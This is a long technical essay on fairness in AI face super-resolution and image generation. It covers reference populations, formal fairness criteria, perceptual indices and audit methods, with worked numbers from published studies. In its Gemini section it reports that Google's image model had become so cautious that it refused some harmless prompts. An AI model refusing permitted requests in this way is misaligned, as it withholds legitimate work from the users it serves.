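The remaining option is not to complete the input. Fabian Offert argues in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, written during the PULSE argument, that the added detail is guesswork, so enlarging unrecognisable faces has no real-world use, except perhaps in games and films. Offert also expects police to use such tools despite the disclaimers. The argument is strong when the aim is to identify someone, but weaker for a family restoring an old portrait, who may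 accept some invented detail if they know about it. It also gives little help with text prompts, since a picture of a doctor has to show some particular doctor.

### When a correction overrides the prompt

Google's Gemini app applied its default mix of people even when the prompt implied a narrower one. In February 2024, Google suspended the app's generation of pictures of people, about three weeks after launching a new image feature. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes complaints about Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

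Google confirmed the fault the next day. Its senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that because the app has users all over the world, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But he said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for. The tuning that produced the range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

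A preferred demographic mix should fill only what the prompt leaves open. "A Viking" names no race, but it names a people and a period, which determine whose proportions apply. OpenAI's 2022 technique applied to any prompt about a person that specified neither race nor gender. "A Viking" meets that condition, so checking for words about race and gender is not enough to decide when to apply a correction. An operator should test a correction on prompts that leave the person open, prompts that name a group, and prompts that name a time or place. Some historical crowds were mixed, and for those the target is the mix of that time and place.

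Raghavan does not say how the model was tuned or what proportions the tuning aimed for. Without a stated target, outsiders could see that the images of Vikings were wrong but could not check whether the images of football players were what Google intended.

### Declaring a target and checking the output

The system that Nizam and Davis published in April 2026 requires a stated target. It works with existing image generators and changes only the prompts:

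1. The user chooses a scope, such as the United States, the whole world, equal shares or a custom mix.
2. A language model, GPT-4o in their tests, looks up the proportions for the prompt. It returns them with sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The system divides the pictures among more specific prompts in those proportions. In the paper's illustration, the figures for doctors are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. A batch of 50 would contain 27, 10, 3 and 10 pictures respectively.
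4. If the language model finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed.
5. It saves the prompt, scope, percentages, confidence and sources, so that someone can review them later.

To check the result, a program classifies the skin tone of each generated face. The alignment error is the sum, over all groups, of (observed share − target share)², so a perfect match scores zero. With a target of one third each for light, medium and dark skin, an output of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.127.

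Without correction, pictures of 30 occupations from one version of Stable Diffusion scored an average of 0.129 against that target. Correcting toward equal shares lowered the average to 0.030. In pictures of prestigious jobs such as judge and surgeon, the share of faces with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%.

The check is weaker when the target comes from employment statistics, because those count people by race while the classifier measures skin tone. As a stress test, the researchers requested 50 pictures of people who were 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian. The classifier put 43 faces in the darkest skin type. Only 40 prompts had asked for a Black person, so at least three of those faces came from other prompts. Only one face fell in the three next-darkest types. For targets defined by race, the researchers report only whether skin tones moved in the expected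 direction.

The alignment error can also be low when the target is wrong. If GPT-4o returned a false figure for Black doctors, the system could match it perfectly and pass. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that these targets may be inaccurate or biased, and rely on the logged sources and confidence scores as safeguards. But the same language model produces both the figures and the confidence scores. A person therefore has to open each source and confirm the number, the year, the country and the definition of each group, and this should not be the person who wants the pictures. A system that answers thousands of different prompts a day would need targets approved in advance for common subjects and a fixed fallback for the rest.

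An accurate figure can still be a poor target. The researchers chose equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime" instead of using arrest records, because those records reflect policing patterns. But they accepted employment statistics for doctors, although those may also reflect who had the chance to study medicine. There may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but using a language model to retrieve statistics does not provide them.

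### Who draws the groups

Every option except keeping the training data's default and declining to complete the input requires a list of groups, and no list is neutral. Jalal and colleagues ask whether South Asians and East Asians should count as one group or two, and whether to divide racial groups further by gender. They prove that a program working from ambiguous inputs cannot be equally accurate for White people and Asians and also be equally accurate for White people, South Asians and East Asians. They add that people who drew racial categories have often harmed the minorities those categories were supposed to protect.

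A person's race also depends on how it is measured. Self-reported race predicts voting better, while race as perceived by others is more informative about discrimination. Jalal and colleagues cite a study in which Howell and Emerson measured race in five ways and reached widely different conclusions from the same data.

Generated faces make this choice harder. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues note in *Stable Bias* that the usual definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people, whereas a generated face belongs to nobody. It can have a perceived race but not a self-identified one. An operator who takes a target from a census in which people described themselves, then measures the output with an attribute classifier, is comparing self-identified race with race inferred from appearance. The operator can estimate the difference by running the classifier on photographs of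 people who have stated their own race.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. If the worry is that viewers will never see a dark-skinned surgeon, perceived appearance is what counts, and skin tone may be a better measure than race. If an institution wants its pictures to match its staff records, it has to start from the categories staff used to describe themselves.

A model can also show groups in the correct proportions while making the members of a group look alike. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress. Raising the share of Middle Eastern men in its output to one sixth would meet an equal-shares target but repeat the stereotype more often.

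### What to write down

The data rules in the European Commission's text of the AI Act already require developers of high-risk systems to address where their data came from and what they assume it represents. Any operator can keep a similar short record for the reference population. In the example below, a hypothetical museum restores damaged portraits of dock workers from the 1950s.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
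|---|---|---|
| Population | The people whose proportions apply, with place and period | Workers at the city's docks, 1950–1959 |
| Source | The document, the exact figures and who checked them | Employment registers, with totals checked by the archivist |
| Date | The year of the figures, the day of the decision and the next review | Registers from 1955, adopted before the first restoration, with a review if others turn up |
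| Groups | The categories, who drew them, and whether they record self-identified or perceived race | Categories chosen by the dock's clerks, so perceived |
| Reason | Why this population and not the next-best candidate | The portraits show these workers, and the city's present residents have a different mix |

The operator should complete the record before looking at any output, since almost any result will match some population chosen afterwards. Repeating the calculation with the next-best candidate also helps. For the blurred face at the start, changing A's share from 80% to 50% changes the most probable answer from A to B. When the answer changes, whoever chose the population has decided it, so the record should include both results.

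## Stating what a fair completion would be

An operator who has chosen a reference population still has to decide how the completions should relate to it. Jalal and colleagues define four criteria for this, and a program can meet one of them while badly failing another.

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a photograph so blurred that it carries no information about which group they belong to. Of these people, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the program's prior has the same proportions. The program can only choose how often to return a face from each group. On average, three possible rules give these results:

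| Rule | Members of A shown as A | Members of B shown as B | Completions showing A / B | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable group | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 1,000 / 0 | 200 |
| Sampling at 80/20 | 640 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 800 / 200 | 320 |
| Sampling at 50/50 | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 500 / 500 | 500 |

The most-probable rule makes the fewest errors, but all of them affect members of B. Sampling at 80/20, which is posterior sampling here, makes 160 errors in each group, which is 20% of A and 80% of B. Sampling at 50/50 gives both groups an error rate of 50%, but half the completions show B when only a fifth of the people belong to it.

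### The four criteria

As before, x is the original and y is the input. The completion is x̂, g and h are any two groups, and ∈ means "belongs to".

Representation demographic parity, or parity for short, requires the program to show members of every group as members of their own group equally often:

Pr(x̂ ∈ g | x ∈ g) is the same for every g

Of the three rules, only sampling at 50/50 passes. The name comes from demographic parity in decisions such as lending, where the good outcome, a loan, is the same for everybody, whereas here it differs by group. Parity also sets no minimum for the common rate, so a program that showed every member of A as B and every member of B as A would pass with a rate of zero.

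Proportional representation requires the completions to have the same mix as the originals:

Pr(x̂ ∈ g) = Pr(x ∈ g) for every g

Only sampling at 80/20 passes. But this criterion concerns only totals, so a program can pass while ignoring good evidence. Suppose that 600 of the photographs are clear enough to establish that the person belongs to A. The other 400, from 200 members of each group, carry no information about group. A program that ignored all the photographs and drew at 80/20 would again return 800 faces from A and 200 from B, but it would show 120 of the 600 people clearly identifiable as A as members of B.

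Conditional proportional representation excludes such a program by applying the requirement to each input separately:

Pr(x̂ ∈ g | y) = Pr(x ∈ g | y) for every g and every y

In the example with clearer photographs, the program must return A for all 600 clear ones and for half of the other 400. It must draw at random whenever the input doesn't determine the group, because a fixed answer would assign all such inputs to one group.

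Symmetric pairwise error requires mistakes between two groups to be equally common in both directions:

Pr(x̂ ∈ g and x ∈ h) = Pr(x̂ ∈ h and x ∈ g) for every g and h

Suppose 800 people belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the model completes each input as A 80% of the time and as B 20% of the time. On average, it shows 160 members of A as B and 160 members of B as A. This meets the criterion, which compares the number of people misrepresented in each group rather than the rate.

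Any program that meets the conditional criterion also has symmetric errors. The program receives only the input, so once the input is fixed, its random draw is independent of who is in the photograph. If the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the probability that the person belongs to A and the completion shows a member of B is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The probability of the reverse error is also 0.16. The two probabilities are equal for every input, so they are equal across all inputs combined.

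Symmetric errors in turn guarantee proportional representation, because each group gains as many faces as it loses. With two groups, the reverse is also true. With three, the totals can be right even though the errors are not symmetric, for example if a program shows 50 members of A as B, 50 of B as C and 50 of C as A.

### Why parity and proportionality conflict

In the fully blurred example, let q be the probability that the program returns A. The program then represents members of A correctly with probability q and members of B with probability 1 − q. Parity requires q = 0.5, while proportional representation requires q = 0.8.

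Better photographs reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Suppose the program represents 90% of each group correctly. Errors remove 80 of A's 800 members and can add at most 20 from B, so at most 740 completions show A. A is underrepresented whenever both groups have the same accuracy rate below 100%, because equal error rates take more people out of the larger group than they can bring in. Jalal and colleagues prove that no program can meet both criteria when one group makes up more than half the population and the inputs cannot always distinguish its members from everyone else.

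When no group is a majority, a program can meet both criteria, but meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, give two examples with equal numbers of White, Black and Asian people. In one, the program represents half of each group correctly, so it meets the parity criterion. But whenever it gets a Black or Asian person wrong, it shows a White face. For 100 people from each group, it returns 150 White faces, 75 Black and 75 Asian.

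In the other example, the program gets every White person right but shows every Black person as Asian and every Asian person as Black. The proportions are perfect and the errors are symmetric, so an audit that reported only those two results would miss the failure.

### What happens when someone redraws the groups

Whether parity holds also depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose B consists of two subgroups, B1 and B2, and the blurred photographs carry no information about these either. To treat A, B1 and B2 equally, the program must draw each a third of the time, so that each has a representation rate of one third. But then a member of B is reconstructed as a member of B two times in three, while a member of A is reconstructed as a member of A only one time in three, so parity fails between A and B.

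For any group B made up of subgroups B1 and B2, the representation rate includes both people whom the program showed in the correct subgroup and people whom it showed in the other one. If A, B1 and B2 all have the same rate, B as a whole can match A only if the program never confuses B1 with B2. Jalal and colleagues use this argument to prove their result about counting Asians as one group or two.

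The argument extends to every possible grouping. If a program returns a picture that differs from the original, someone can split a larger group so that the original and the completion fall into different subgroups. Parity will then fail either with the larger group whole or with it split. Only perfect reconstruction achieves parity under every grouping. A developer who reports parity therefore has to say which groups it holds for, and a critic can usually find others for which it fails.

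The conditional criterion does not have this problem. Posterior sampling meets it for every grouping at once without a list of groups, a property that Jalal and colleagues call obliviousness. They also prove that no other method does. If a program's chance of returning a picture from any given set equals that set's posterior probability for every input, the program is sampling from the posterior.

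The proof assumes a correct prior and an exact sampler. An operator can rarely confirm either, because checking the conditional criterion directly requires knowing the true posterior for each input. Symmetric error is easier to check, since the test requires only originals with known labels. Asymmetric errors show that the program isn't sampling from the right posterior. Symmetric errors are weaker evidence that it is, because the program that ignored the 600 clear photographs also had symmetric errors.

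Jalal and colleagues tried this test on 500 faces from FFHQ, which they shrank 32-fold in each direction and restored by posterior sampling. An automatic classifier labeled the faces by age and glasses. The program removed glasses from 10 adults and added them to 8 others. Among people without glasses, it turned 10 children into adults and 10 adults into children. The researchers had not told the program to balance either trait. The numbers are small but close to what the theory predicts.

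### The minority's higher error rate

In the same test, the program misclassified 5 of the 10 children with glasses but only 19 of the 301 adults without glasses. Ten children are too few for a reliable rate, but if errors are symmetric, we would expect the smaller group to have the higher error rate.

With two groups of different sizes, posterior sampling unavoidably gives the smaller group a higher error rate. If the program makes the same number of errors on 800 people as on 200, the smaller group's error rate is four times as high. Clearer photographs lower both rates without changing the ratio. In the example with 600 clear photographs, posterior sampling makes 100 errors on each group, which is 12.5% of A and 50% of B. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this disparity as a limit of their preferred method.

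An operator who wants equal error rates can change the prior. With two groups, the operator can sample as though they were the same size. Equal numbers of errors would then mean equal error rates, and a group's error rate does not depend on how many of its members submit photographs. In the fully blurred example, this is the 50/50 rule, which represents 60 more members of B correctly than sampling at 80/20, and 240 fewer members of A.

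The tradeoff depends on the photographs. In the clearer example, every member of B has an ambiguous photograph, but only one member of A in four does. If the program assumes the groups are equal in size, an ambiguous photograph is four times as likely to show a member of B, so it returns B for 80% of them. It now represents 80% of each group correctly and makes 200 errors, the same number as posterior sampling with the true proportions. However, it no longer represents the groups proportionally, since 320 of the completions show B.

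For three or more groups, suitable weights always exist, but they need not be equal. The proof starts from the weights that bring the best- and worst-represented groups as close together as possible. If a gap remained, a small increase in the weights of the worst-represented groups would narrow it, so there can be no gap. Finding the weights requires a list of groups, and the result holds only for that list.

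Whether to make this change is partly an ethical question. Jalal and colleagues explain that their conditional criterion treats individuals equally and therefore represents groups in proportion to their size. That conflicts with the reparative argument for giving some groups extra weight, and an operator who accepts that argument has to name those groups.

They also admit that none of their criteria measure picture quality. A program could return sharp faces for A and badly distorted ones for B and still pass, as long as a classifier recognised the distorted faces as members of B.

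### When every face is in the right group

In *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) start from that last weakness, objecting that the earlier criteria treat each completion as either entirely right or entirely wrong. If one program returns blank images for a group and another returns faces that only just miss the right category, both have a representation rate of zero for that group.

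A program can also meet all four criteria while treating a group badly. Suppose the photographs always show whether a person belongs to A or B. The program returns varied, realistic faces for members of A but the same face for all 200 members of B. It still meets the criteria for A and B because it puts everyone in the correct group.

This program would fail if auditors tested the conditional criterion on every possible grouping, because the single face would form a group of its own and appear far too often. But nobody can test every grouping, and the program would pass an audit that uses only A and B.

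Ohayon and colleagues therefore compare whole collections of pictures. Their Group Perceptual Index is the distance between the distribution of a group's originals and the distribution of the completions made from that group's inputs:

GPI(g) = d( p(x | g), p(x̂ | g) )

Here g is the group of the person in the original, even if the completion shows a different group. A lower index is better, and zero means the two distributions are identical. A program achieves "perceptual fairness" if every group has the same index.

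Several distances can serve as d. The simplest to calculate is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. In the fully blurred example, assume the program returns realistic, varied faces and no face could belong to both groups. Under 80/20 sampling, the originals from A are 100% A faces, and their completions are 80% A and 20% B. The index is therefore (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2 for A and, by the same calculation, 0.8 for B.

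| Rule | Index for A | Index for B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, with varied faces | 0 | 1 |
| Sampling at 80/20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sampling at 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this simple case the index equals the group's error rate, so perceptual fairness and parity agree. They differ when faces within a group become distorted or repetitive. The program that returned a single face for everyone in B would have an index close to 1 for B and could have one of 0 for A.

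Ohayon and colleagues prove that, with total variation, a group's representation rate is at least 1 minus its index. The same lower limit applies to variety, measured as the share of the group's originals that fall within the range of pictures the program produces for that group. A low index therefore guarantees both that most completions belong to the group and that they cover most of it.

### Limits set by blur and by majorities

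When inputs are severely degraded, a program cannot achieve a perfect index for every group at once. It can achieve one for any single group by ignoring its input and returning random members of that group. In the fully blurred example, always returning varied faces from A gives A a perfect index of 0 and B an index of 1. If the program returns A with probability q, A's index is 1 − q and B's is q, so the two add up to 1.

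Even in less extreme cases, the theorem rules out an index of zero for both groups if their degraded pictures overlap more than their originals do. To reach zero for both when the same blurred photograph could show a member of either group, the program would have to return only A faces for members of A and only B faces for members of B, without knowing which group the person in the photograph belonged to.

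Another theorem concerns programs whose completions, taken together, have exactly the same distribution as the originals. Exact posterior sampling with the right prior is one example. If such a program has a non-zero index for any group, and one group makes up more than half the population, then the groups' indices under total variation cannot all be equal, because the majority does better than at least one other group.

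Because there are only two groups and the overall distribution is right, any excess of one kind of face among A's completions must match a shortage of that kind among B's. Group size times index must therefore be the same for both groups (800 × 0.2 = 200 × 0.8). With these group sizes, A's index is always a quarter of B's. This is the same conflict as the one between parity and proportional representation, but it covers quality and variety as well as group membership.

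### Old Asian and old non-Asian faces

To compare their index with parity, Ohayon and colleagues needed faces whose groups were known. They took a set of celebrity portraits and used an image generator to make four versions of each: young Asian, old Asian, young non-Asian and old non-Asian. They kept a portrait only if a FairFace classifier put all four versions into the intended groups, which left 1,356 faces in each group.

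They then shrank the faces by factors from 4 to 32 in each direction and restored them with up to 11 existing programs. For parity, they counted how often the classifier put a completion into the correct combination of age and ethnicity. For the index, they used Kernel Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them. Here the network was the same FairFace classifier.

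Young non-Asian faces did best on both measures. Of the two older groups, old Asian faces had a clearly worse index. Parity suggested that the two groups were treated equally, because their representation rates were similar for most programs and both were close to zero at 32-fold shrinking.

To find out which measure was misleading, the researchers classified age and ethnicity separately. The programs preserved age about equally well in the two groups, but they preserved ethnicity better for old non-Asian people. The combined category had hidden this difference because a completion counted as correct only if it preserved both traits. When the programs made nearly all the old faces young, hardly any completions could count as correct, even if they preserved ethnicity.

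In another test, the researchers altered the inputs to a restoration program so that young people came back with wrinkles. When they did this to the non-Asian group, the index for that group revealed the change, but parity by ethnicity did not, because the faces still looked non-Asian. Parity would have revealed it only if the auditor had thought to include age.

These results support checking more than group membership, but the index depends on the network that supplies the features. With two general-purpose networks, it still showed a disadvantage for old Asian faces, though the disadvantage was smaller. With a third, Inception-v3, it sometimes showed the opposite. The separate check on ethnicity suggests that an auditor who used only Inception-v3 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

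The FairFace classifier selected the test faces, evaluated the completions and supplied the features, so a flaw in it could affect all three. The faces were synthetic, and the prompt for the older ones asked for a "120 years old human". The gap may differ in size for photographs of real old people.

Groups can also have equal indices when the completions are bad for all of them. A program that returned blank images for everyone would achieve perceptual fairness, so an auditor should report each group's index as well as the gap. The index compares collections, so it doesn't test whether a completion resembles the person in the photograph. A program that gave every member of B the face of a different member of B could have a perfect index. Ohayon and colleagues add that equal indices for one set of groups do not guarantee equal indices for another.

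### Matching the criterion to the use

Parity and symmetric error both depend on counting errors. As Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Should Be Generated?*, there are no errors to count when a prompt asks for an invented character. An auditor can still compare the mix of outputs for a prompt with a target mix.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, define bias as that difference and divide it into two parts:

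total bias = (share at the chosen guidance − share at a reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target)

Suppose the target is 50% women, and the model returns 40% at the reference setting and 30% with stronger guidance. The model then accounts for 10 points of the 20-point shortfall, and the stronger guidance accounts for the other 10. Separating the two is useful because correcting a model at one guidance setting may not correct it at others. Kim and colleagues found that the outputs of models corrected at one setting drifted away from the target when the guidance changed.

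*Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) requires a language generator to keep each group's share of the output close to its share of the training examples seen so far. The paper proves that this is possible under fairly broad conditions, but not always by a procedure limited to finitely many yes-or-no membership queries at each step.

None of these formulas supplies the target. For "a CEO in the United States", Zheng and colleagues list three plausible targets for the share of women: 33.0% (their share of current chief executives), 49.8% (their share of residents) and 50.0% (equal shares). Laszkiewicz and colleagues propose a criterion with a built-in target, under which a program should return all groups equally often whenever the input carries no information about group. In the 1,000-person example, sampling at 50/50 would meet this criterion, but posterior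 sampling at 80/20 would not. This criterion agrees with the conditional one only when the groups are the same size, as they were in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' test set.

They recommend parity for decompressing stored pictures, because the content should be preserved equally well for every group. They recommend proportional representation for making a synthetic dataset, because the overall mix matters more than any one reconstruction. They advise against dropping either criterion completely. The table extends their advice to the other criteria.

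| Criterion | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | Restoring pictures of real people when a fixed list of groups should have equal error rates | Fails for some other list of groups unless reconstruction is perfect |
| Proportional representation | Making a synthetic dataset, or a batch of images from one prompt with a stated target | Can hold while the program ignores the evidence in individual inputs |
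| Conditional proportional representation | Restoring photographs when the reference population is known but the groups are disputed | Gives the smaller of two groups a higher error rate, and is hard to verify |
| Symmetric pairwise error | Testing a supposed posterior sampler on originals with known labels | Can hold when a program gets every member of two groups wrong |
| Equal Group Perceptual Index | Finding groups whose completions are less realistic or less varied, alongside a check on group membership | Doesn't test resemblance to the individual, and depends on the feature network |

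## Auditing face super-resolution

An audit of a program that enlarges faces measures how often people come back looking like members of another group, and which groups this happens to most. The auditor can work in this order:

1. Collect test photographs with known labels, the same number from each group.
2. Shrink them by a known method, so that every completion has an original to compare it with.
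3. Run the program several times on each small image, with the settings that people use in practice.
4. Label the completions with an attribute classifier and report each group's results separately.
5. Repeat the test on uninformative inputs, which carry as little evidence about the attribute as possible.
6. Ask people to label a sample of the originals and the completions.

The 2024 benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues covers most of this list. Its scores are easy to misread and the five methods it tested are now dated, but its design still works for newer programs.

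### Test photographs and training data

A test set with equal numbers from each group makes every group's error rate about equally precise, and the auditor can weight the rates afterwards to match any reference population. Even with 200 faces in a group, an error rate near one third is uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way, so a small gap between groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

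Laszkiewicz and colleagues started from FairFace, whose roughly 87,000 training photographs are divided about evenly among seven racial categories. They drew from it a subset of about 20,000 photographs, called UnfairFace, that matches the racial mix of CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity pictures. More than 80% of the faces in UnfairFace are White, and 0.05%, or about ten, are Southeast Asian. The researchers trained each method once on each set and tested both versions on the same 1,400 faces, 200 from each category.

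Because the test faces stay the same, a difference between the two versions must come from the training data. The racial mix may not be the only cause, since UnfairFace also has fewer than a quarter as many photographs as FairFace.

The benchmark compares methods rather than finished products. Models already trained on the usual portrait collections did badly on FairFace, where cropping and camera angles vary more, so the researchers retrained every model. An operator assessing a particular product has to test that product itself, on photographs framed like those it was designed for.

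### Degradation and settings

The researchers reduced each test photograph to 128×128 pixels, treated the result as the original, and shrank it again to 16×16. Each input pixel then corresponded to 64 output pixels.

Real photographs are also noisy or out of focus, so an audit should test more than cleanly shrunken images. Ohayon and colleagues added two levels of noise to their inputs and ran separate tests on blurred and very noisy faces, and they found similar patterns across groups each time. Seven of the eleven programs they tested, including the face restorers CodeFormer, GFPGAN and DiffBIR, gave completely wrong outputs when images were shrunk more than eightfold in each direction. An auditor should therefore find the range in which a program works before comparing groups within it.

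The test conditions should also include the program's settings. *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models Should Account for the Generation* (2026), a position paper on medical imaging, recommends testing each group under every sampler, step count and numerical precision that people might plausibly use. It adds that reusing random seeds does not make such a comparison a causal test of fairness.

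### How often a face changes race

Of the five methods, PULSE searches a GAN's random inputs for a match to the small image, while Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp) uses a trained network to go straight from the small image to the GAN's inputs. Fair-pSp is a modified version of pSp that is trained on the groups equally often, with a penalty when the predicted race changes. Posterior sampling is the diffusion-type method of Jalal and colleagues. Denoising diffusion restoration models (DDRM) also try to sample from the posterior, but need only about 20 steps.

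The table gives the share of the 1,400 test faces that FairFace's race classifier put in a different category after restoration. Guessing at random among seven categories would be wrong 86% of the time.

| Method | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

DDRM was the worst of the five methods when trained on mostly White faces and close to the best when trained on balanced ones. A buyer who compared methods on one training set could therefore choose a poor method for another. Posterior sampling changed by only two points, which is well within chance.

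All the methods trained on UnfairFace made comparatively few errors on White faces. Error rates were highest for Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest categories in that training set. The rates were much closer together after training on balanced data.

Models trained on UnfairFace, in the first column, learn a prior that doesn't match the test set, so even perfect posterior sampling would turn too many people White. In the second column, the prior and the test set have about the same racial mix, so the remaining errors are a better guide to the method itself. PULSE is the outlier there, since it still changed the apparent race of most people.

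Ordinary quality scores would have missed much of this. After training on UnfairFace, DDRM and posterior sampling both scored 0.16 on structural dissimilarity from the originals, although DDRM made twice as many race errors. DDRM even scored better on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference (0.23 against 0.27). Ohayon and colleagues found the same weakness when they calculated such scores separately for each group. Young Asian and young non-Asian faces had similar pixel accuracy and LPIPS, but four other measures were all better for the non-Asian group.

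Posterior sampling tends to produce blurry faces, a flaw the race errors don't measure. The classifier also can't detect everything that matters to a person's appearance. The methods often failed to restore bindis and headscarves, and headscarves stayed blurred even after balanced training.

### Repeated outputs from uninformative inputs

Laszkiewicz and colleagues built seven uninformative inputs, one for each race, by averaging all the test faces of that race and shrinking the average to 4×4 pixels. They generated 100 completions from each input and labelled them by race.

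They summarised the result with a chi-squared score, where k is the number of groups:

score = k × Σ (share of each group − 1/k)²

The score is zero when completions are split equally among the seven groups. It reaches its maximum when every completion belongs to the same group, which gives 7 × [(6/7)² + 6 × (1/7)²] = 6. PULSE's score of 5.67 is close to that maximum, which means that almost every face it produced belonged to one group.

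A second score gives the largest distance between any group's share and one seventh (14.3%). A share can be at most 14.3 points below that, so a larger distance must come from an overrepresented group, whose share is the distance plus one seventh.

| Method and training set | Chi-squared score | Largest deviation | Implied share of the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE, UnfairFace | 5.67 | 0.83 | 97% |
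| DDRM, UnfairFace | 5.20 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Posterior sampling, UnfairFace | 2.85 | 0.57 | 71% |
| PULSE, FairFace | 2.43 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Posterior sampling, FairFace | 0.24 | 0.11 | Cannot be derived |
| DDRM, FairFace | 0.08 | 0.09 | Cannot be derived |

For the models trained on UnfairFace, the most common group was White. Given no evidence, exact posterior sampling would produce White faces at their share of the training data, somewhat more than 80%. PULSE and DDRM produced them at a rate well above that, which suggests majority amplification. The posterior sampling method tested produced them at a lower rate than their share of the training data.

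After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling produced close to equal shares of every group except Black people. Black faces made up about 5% of DDRM's completions and 3% of those from posterior sampling, assuming that their shortage is the largest deviation from equal shares in each case.

PULSE was still skewed after training on balanced data. It returned no White faces, and almost all the faces it produced looked Southeast Asian or Latino. One of these groups made up 63% of the completions, and the chi-squared score implies that the other made up about 30%. As in the balanced cat-and-dog test, the search is evidently itself biased, so balancing the data only changed which groups it favoured.

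The researchers also report that a statistical test rejected equal shares for every method. With 700 completions, the test rejects equal shares for any score above about 0.018. A method would fail if one group's share fell from 14.3% to 9.5% while the other groups stayed equal to one another. DDRM's 0.08 and PULSE's 5.67 both fail, so an auditor learns far more from the size of the gap than from the test result.

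### Whether the input is really uninformative

Averaging many faces removes individual features, but shrinking the average preserves its overall colour. A 4×4 average of Black faces may therefore be darker than one of White faces, and six of the seven inputs came from groups other than White. If the inputs did retain these colour differences, a good sampler should have returned a smaller share of White faces than the training data contained, which may be why posterior sampling returned 71% White faces. This would also make PULSE's 97% harder to justify.

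An auditor can look for a leak by reporting results for each of the seven inputs separately. If the mix of completions follows the group behind each average, the inputs carry evidence of group. The auditor can also train a simple classifier on 4×4 versions of individual faces and see whether it identifies the group more accurately than chance, which is one in seven. Merging all the groups into one average does not fully solve the problem, because a medium skin colour is still evidence for some groups over others.

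The repeated-output test does not work on pSp and fair-pSp because they return the same face every time they are given the same input. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried adding random noise to the 4×4 inputs to get varied outputs. The chi-squared score for fair-pSp fell from 1.21 to 0.73 with balanced training, while the score for pSp rose from 2.20 to 2.57. They do not yet recommend this version of the test, because nobody knows how much noise is appropriate and the noise itself adds variety.

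Some newer programs raise the same difficulty by design. In *Bridging Information Asymmetry*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a restorer to give nearly the same face on repeated runs. Agreement between runs shows only that the program is consistent, and its answer may still be wrong. To audit such programs, an auditor needs photographs of many different people instead of many runs on a few photographs.

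Audits also need to check variety within a group. When images were shrunk sixteenfold, every program Ohayon and colleagues tested covered the range of young non-Asian faces better than that of young Asian faces.

### An error in the parity formula

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also score how far each method is from parity, meaning equal success rates across groups. They convert the groups' rates into shares that add up to one and compare those with equal shares. Their definition uses success rates, but their formula for estimating the score adds up errors, and they describe their chart of error rates as a rescaled version of the same quantity, so the published scores probably use errors.

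Both versions give zero only when the groups are equal, but their scores can otherwise be very different. Suppose a program is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another. The success rates become shares of 53% and 47%, which give a chi-squared score of 0.003. The error rates of 10% and 20% become shares of 33% and 67%, which give a score of 0.11, about 32 times as large.

When most completions are wrong, the effect reverses. If the program is right for 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the second group does twice as well, but the score computed from error rates is only 0.003. PULSE and DDRM got most faces wrong after training on UnfairFace, so their published parity scores (0.34 and 0.70) may understate the imbalance in successes. Publishing each group's plain rate avoids this problem.

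### How far to trust the race classifier

The FairFace classifier assigns the labelled race to only about 71% of FairFace photographs. To limit the effect of these errors, Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested only on faces that it had labelled correctly. This selection favours people whose faces the classifier treats as typical of their category, and the classifier can still mislabel the completions.

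An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the totals. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of group A but also labels 30% of group B as A. If it labels 60% of the completions as A, the true share s satisfies 0.6 = 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s), so s is 50%. The classifier's errors would therefore overstate A's share by 10 percentage points.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, which can differ between sharp photographs and generated faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight text-to-image models, therefore tested the FairFace classifier on the models' own output. The researchers prompted for 100 images of each combination of gender, race and age. The classifier reliably told Asian from White faces and was almost perfect on gender. The researchers dropped the racial categories on which it was less certain, which made their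 results more reliable but left those groups out of the audit. The test also depends on the generator, since a face that fails to match its prompt looks like a classifier error.

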